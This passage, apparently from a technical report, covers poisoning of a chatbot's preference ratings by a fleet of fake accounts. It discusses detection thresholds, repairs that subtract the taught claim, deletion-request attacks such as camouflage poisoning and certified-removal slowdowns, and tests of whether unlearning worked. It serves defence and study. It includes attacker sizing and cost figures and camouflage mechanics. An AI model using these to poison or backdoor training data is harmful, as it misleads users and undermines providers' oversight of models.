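| 400 | 87.5% | 75% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 4,000 | 98.75% | 97.5% | 95% |

A detector that finds 90% of a fleet would leave 40 of the herbal extract's 400 ratings, which is below the threshold of 100. The same detector would leave 400 of 4,000 ratings, as many as the original fleet had. An operator who expects the provider to find a share $R$ of the fleet can compensate by submitting $T/(1-R)$ ratings, where $T$ is the threshold. That is 1,000 ratings if the provider finds 90% and 10,000 if it finds 99%. With one rating per account and US phone numbers at 26 cents each, verification would cost $260 in the first case and $2,600 in the second. The main weakness of this strategy is that larger fleets are presumably easier to notice.

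Recall in the formula is measured in ratings, not accounts. A provider that found 399 of 400 accounts would still have a problem if the missed account had left 100 ratings. A cap on ratings per account prevents this.

The patch experiment's apparent fit with the formula is probably a coincidence. Finding 80% of 500 images leaves exactly 100, but Goel and colleagues saw similar trends when they poisoned only 100 images in total, so a much smaller remainder must have been enough there.

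One of Li and colleagues' experiments does not fit the formula. They poisoned 500 training images with the Witches' Brew attack, and their tracing method found 19.4% of them, or about 97. Retraining without the flagged images stopped the attack completely, although about 403 poisoned images remained. When they instead removed those 403 and kept the 97, the attack succeeded every time. No single threshold for the number of poisoned images can fit both results. The flagged set also contained many clean images, which makes the comparison a little uneven. With the frequency attack, by contrast, retraining worked only after the researchers had removed nearly all of the poison.

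Ratings also differ in how much they affect the model, and those on prompts where the model is undecided have the most effect. A provider might therefore do better by finding the fleet's 150 most influential ratings than by finding 300 that happened to come from carelessly set up accounts. This is a reason to combine account linking with influence scores, even though the scores are imprecise.

### Repairs that work from the claim

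If the provider can't find enough of the ratings, it can start from what they taught. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, describe a method for developers who no longer have the training data. They write new examples of the corruption, such as fresh photographs with the same patch, and briefly train the damaged model on them so that it gets worse. The change in the weights shows roughly which direction the original poison had pushed them, and the method then moves the weights the other way:

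$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{damaged}} - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{worse}} - \theta_{\text{damaged}})$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. For patches, the researchers chose the smallest value that brought the attack's success rate on the new examples down to 1%. They report that this nearly eliminated the attack with little harm to accuracy. A provider could do something similar by writing its own praise for the herbal extract, and then it wouldn't matter how many of the fleet's ratings it had found. So far the method has worked only on image classifiers.

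Results from language models also suggest that knowing exactly what to remove matters a lot. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) trained poisoned models to state their own trigger phrases, then used those phrases in the removal. The success rates of five backdoors fell to about 5% or less. With triggers guessed by an automated search instead, the rates stayed between 36% and 100%. A rating fleet doesn't need a trigger, but a provider that knows the precise claim to remove is in a similar position to one that knows the trigger phrase.

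The operator may also have taught the model a second claim that nobody has noticed. Removing the known claim may remove that one too. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) installed up to four backdoors together in one model and then removed a single known one, which also removed 52 of the 60 others (87%) across its tests. Eight remained, however, so one repair may not fix everything, and two claims taught through ratings may be less closely connected than backdoors installed together.

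The work closest to the ratings case is *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025), which deals with chatbots trained through a reward model. When the chatbot gives a bad answer, the method identifies the preference records responsible, reverses their effect on the reward model by gradient ascent, and then adjusts the chatbot to fit the corrected scores. The paper argues against retraining partly because deleting a record also removes anything useful it taught. That is a good argument when the records came from honest people who made mistakes, but it is weaker for a fleet, whose ratings the provider has little reason to keep.

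These repairs leave the stored data unchanged. If the provider edits this month's model but leaves 100 undetected ratings in its dataset, the next model trained on that dataset can learn the claim again. The provider would have to repeat the repair after each training run on that dataset, or add enough correct examples about the extract to outweigh the remaining ratings.

### When a deletion request is the attack

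An operator can also turn removal against the provider. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that plants two sets of records, one that teaches the model a false lesson and another, the camouflage, that cancels it. A model trained on both behaves normally and passes its tests. Later the attacker asks the developer to delete the camouflage. Retraining without it lets the false lesson take effect, and the attack works better the more faithfully the developer carries out the request.

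The cancellation is easiest to see in a classifier with two labels, $+1$ and $-1$, whose loss on a record is $-y f(x)$, where $y$ is the label and $f(x)$ is the classifier's output for input $x$. If the camouflage repeats each poisoned record with the opposite label, every pair adds

$$-y f(x) + y f(x) = 0$$

to the total loss, so the two records have no joint effect on training. Deleting one of them leaves the other at full strength. A check for identical inputs with opposite labels would catch this simple version. Di and colleagues therefore also made camouflage from different images with correct labels and changes too small to see.

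They poisoned 0.6% of 50,000 photographs and used another 0.6% as camouflage. When the poison alone worked, the camouflage hid it at least 70% of the time on four types of image classifier and about 30% of the time on two others. The attacker needed detailed knowledge of the model and targeted a single photograph. No one appears to have demonstrated the attack with ratings, although likes and dislikes of the same answer can cancel each other out under KTO.

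The attacker can choose when the attack takes effect. Di and colleagues give the example of a social network whose image filter starts letting through a damaging picture of a politician just before an election. A provider could also upset such a balance without any user requesting a deletion, by purging some suspicious accounts and missing others. This is another reason to test a retrained model before releasing it.

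*Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) describes an attack that increases the computation needed for deletion. It targets certified removal, which makes quick approximate updates and guarantees that the result is statistically close to a retrained model. The system adds up an upper limit on the error from each update and retrains from scratch when the total passes a set value. The attacker submits records that look ordinary but add an unusually large error when the system removes them.

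In tests on four datasets, the attack cut the number of deletions between full retrainings by 67% to 94%. In one case the number fell from 132 to about 8. If a full retraining takes as much computation as 1,000 quick updates, the average computation per deletion rises about thirteenfold. The model's accuracy hardly changed, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the attack. Marchant and colleagues note that an attacker could create fake accounts to control more of the data. Their attack works on simple linear models, and they say certified removal for deep neural networks remained elusive, so a chatbot provider is not exposed to this exact version. But if 400 accounts sent deletion requests one at a time, a provider that retrained after every request would need a similar amount of computation, even if none of the data had been crafted for the attack.

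Both attacks use the right to have personal data erased, which honest people need. Marchant and colleagues cite the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and California's privacy law as granting this right, and they describe a US case and draft British guidance that extend it to models trained on the data. Refusing suspicious requests is a poor defence, because someone who once told a chatbot about an illness should be able to withdraw that conversation without proving good intentions.

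The provider could instead delete the stored data immediately and remove its effect on the model later, in batches, which would avoid most of the extra cost. Whether regulators would accept that delay is a legal question. Before release, the provider could also compare the retrained model's answers with the old model's on the subjects of the deleted ratings. If the requests came from linked accounts, it could also examine the group's remaining ratings.

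All this depends on a record that connects ratings to accounts. Without one, the provider can't easily carry out a request to withdraw a rating, whether it comes from an honest person or an operator. An operator may also use erasure after training just to destroy evidence. The model would already have learned the claim, and the provider would no longer have the ratings it needs for a repair. A method that works from newly written examples would then be one of the few options left.

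### How to tell whether the repair worked

The standard test compares the repaired model with a retrained one, but it can mislead when the provider has missed some of the fleet's ratings. A model retrained on data that still contains 100 of those ratings may also recommend the extract, and a repaired model that matched it would pass. A checkpoint from before the fleet's first rating is a better reference for questions about the extract. The provider should use a recent model for everything else, so that it doesn't mistake months of ordinary progress for damage.

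A provider can also test removal methods on a known poison. Pawelczyk and colleagues recommend planting the poison, training on it, running the removal method and measuring what remains. For example, staff could create 400 ratings for an invented claim, train a test model on them, and try each repair as if they had found only 300. They could then compare each repaired model with one trained without any of the 400, which shows what complete removal would look like. The test would be most informative if the 100 hidden ratings used different prompts from the others.

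Some popular tests are too weak. A membership test asks whether a model's loss on a record is low enough to suggest that the model trained on it. Most of the eight methods did well on a standard version of this test and then failed on the records with added noise. For each of those records, Pawelczyk and colleagues had stored the noise $\xi$, which had standard deviation $\epsilon$, and they calculated

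$$I = \frac{g \cdot \xi}{\epsilon\,\lVert g \rVert}$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the original, noise-free input. If the model has no trace of the noise, these values average zero. A clearly positive average means that the records still influence the model. A provider can't use this on the fleet's own ratings, because it didn't add noise to them, but it can use it to compare removal methods beforehand.

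Rephrased questions test whether the repair removed the claim itself or only changed the model's answers to the known prompts. *RapidUn* (2025), which studies the removal of poison from language models, tests each repaired model both on triggers that appeared in training and on new ones. The provider should likewise keep some of the fleet's prompts out of the repair for testing and write new ones, including casual questions, questions in other languages and questions that come late in a long conversation. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) shows that someone who controls the removal process can produce a model that passes the usual checks but still gives the forbidden content when a particular trigger is present. A rating fleet doesn't control the removal process, but a repair can still fail by accident in an untested context.

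The test also needs enough questions. If the model gives no false answer in 300 independent attempts, the provider can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, since $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05. But zero may be the wrong target if the model sometimes recommended the extract before the fleet arrived. If it did so in 5% of its answers, a good repair should bring the rate back to about 5%. Telling 5% from 8% with reasonable reliability takes a little over 1,000 answers from each model. The test must also check that the answers are correct, because a model that responds to every question about blood pressure with nonsense would pass a test that only counted recommendations.

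The last test is to train the repaired model further and ask it about the claim again. In earlier experiments, further training brought back suppressed knowledge within a few hundred steps, sometimes on harmless text. A model that never learned the claim should get the same extra training for comparison. The provider should also repeat the questions after its next real training run, because that run may include ratings the provider missed. If the claim returns faster in the repaired model than in the comparison model, the edit probably only hid it. If it returns in both, the remaining ratings are probably still teaching it, and the provider has to resume the search.
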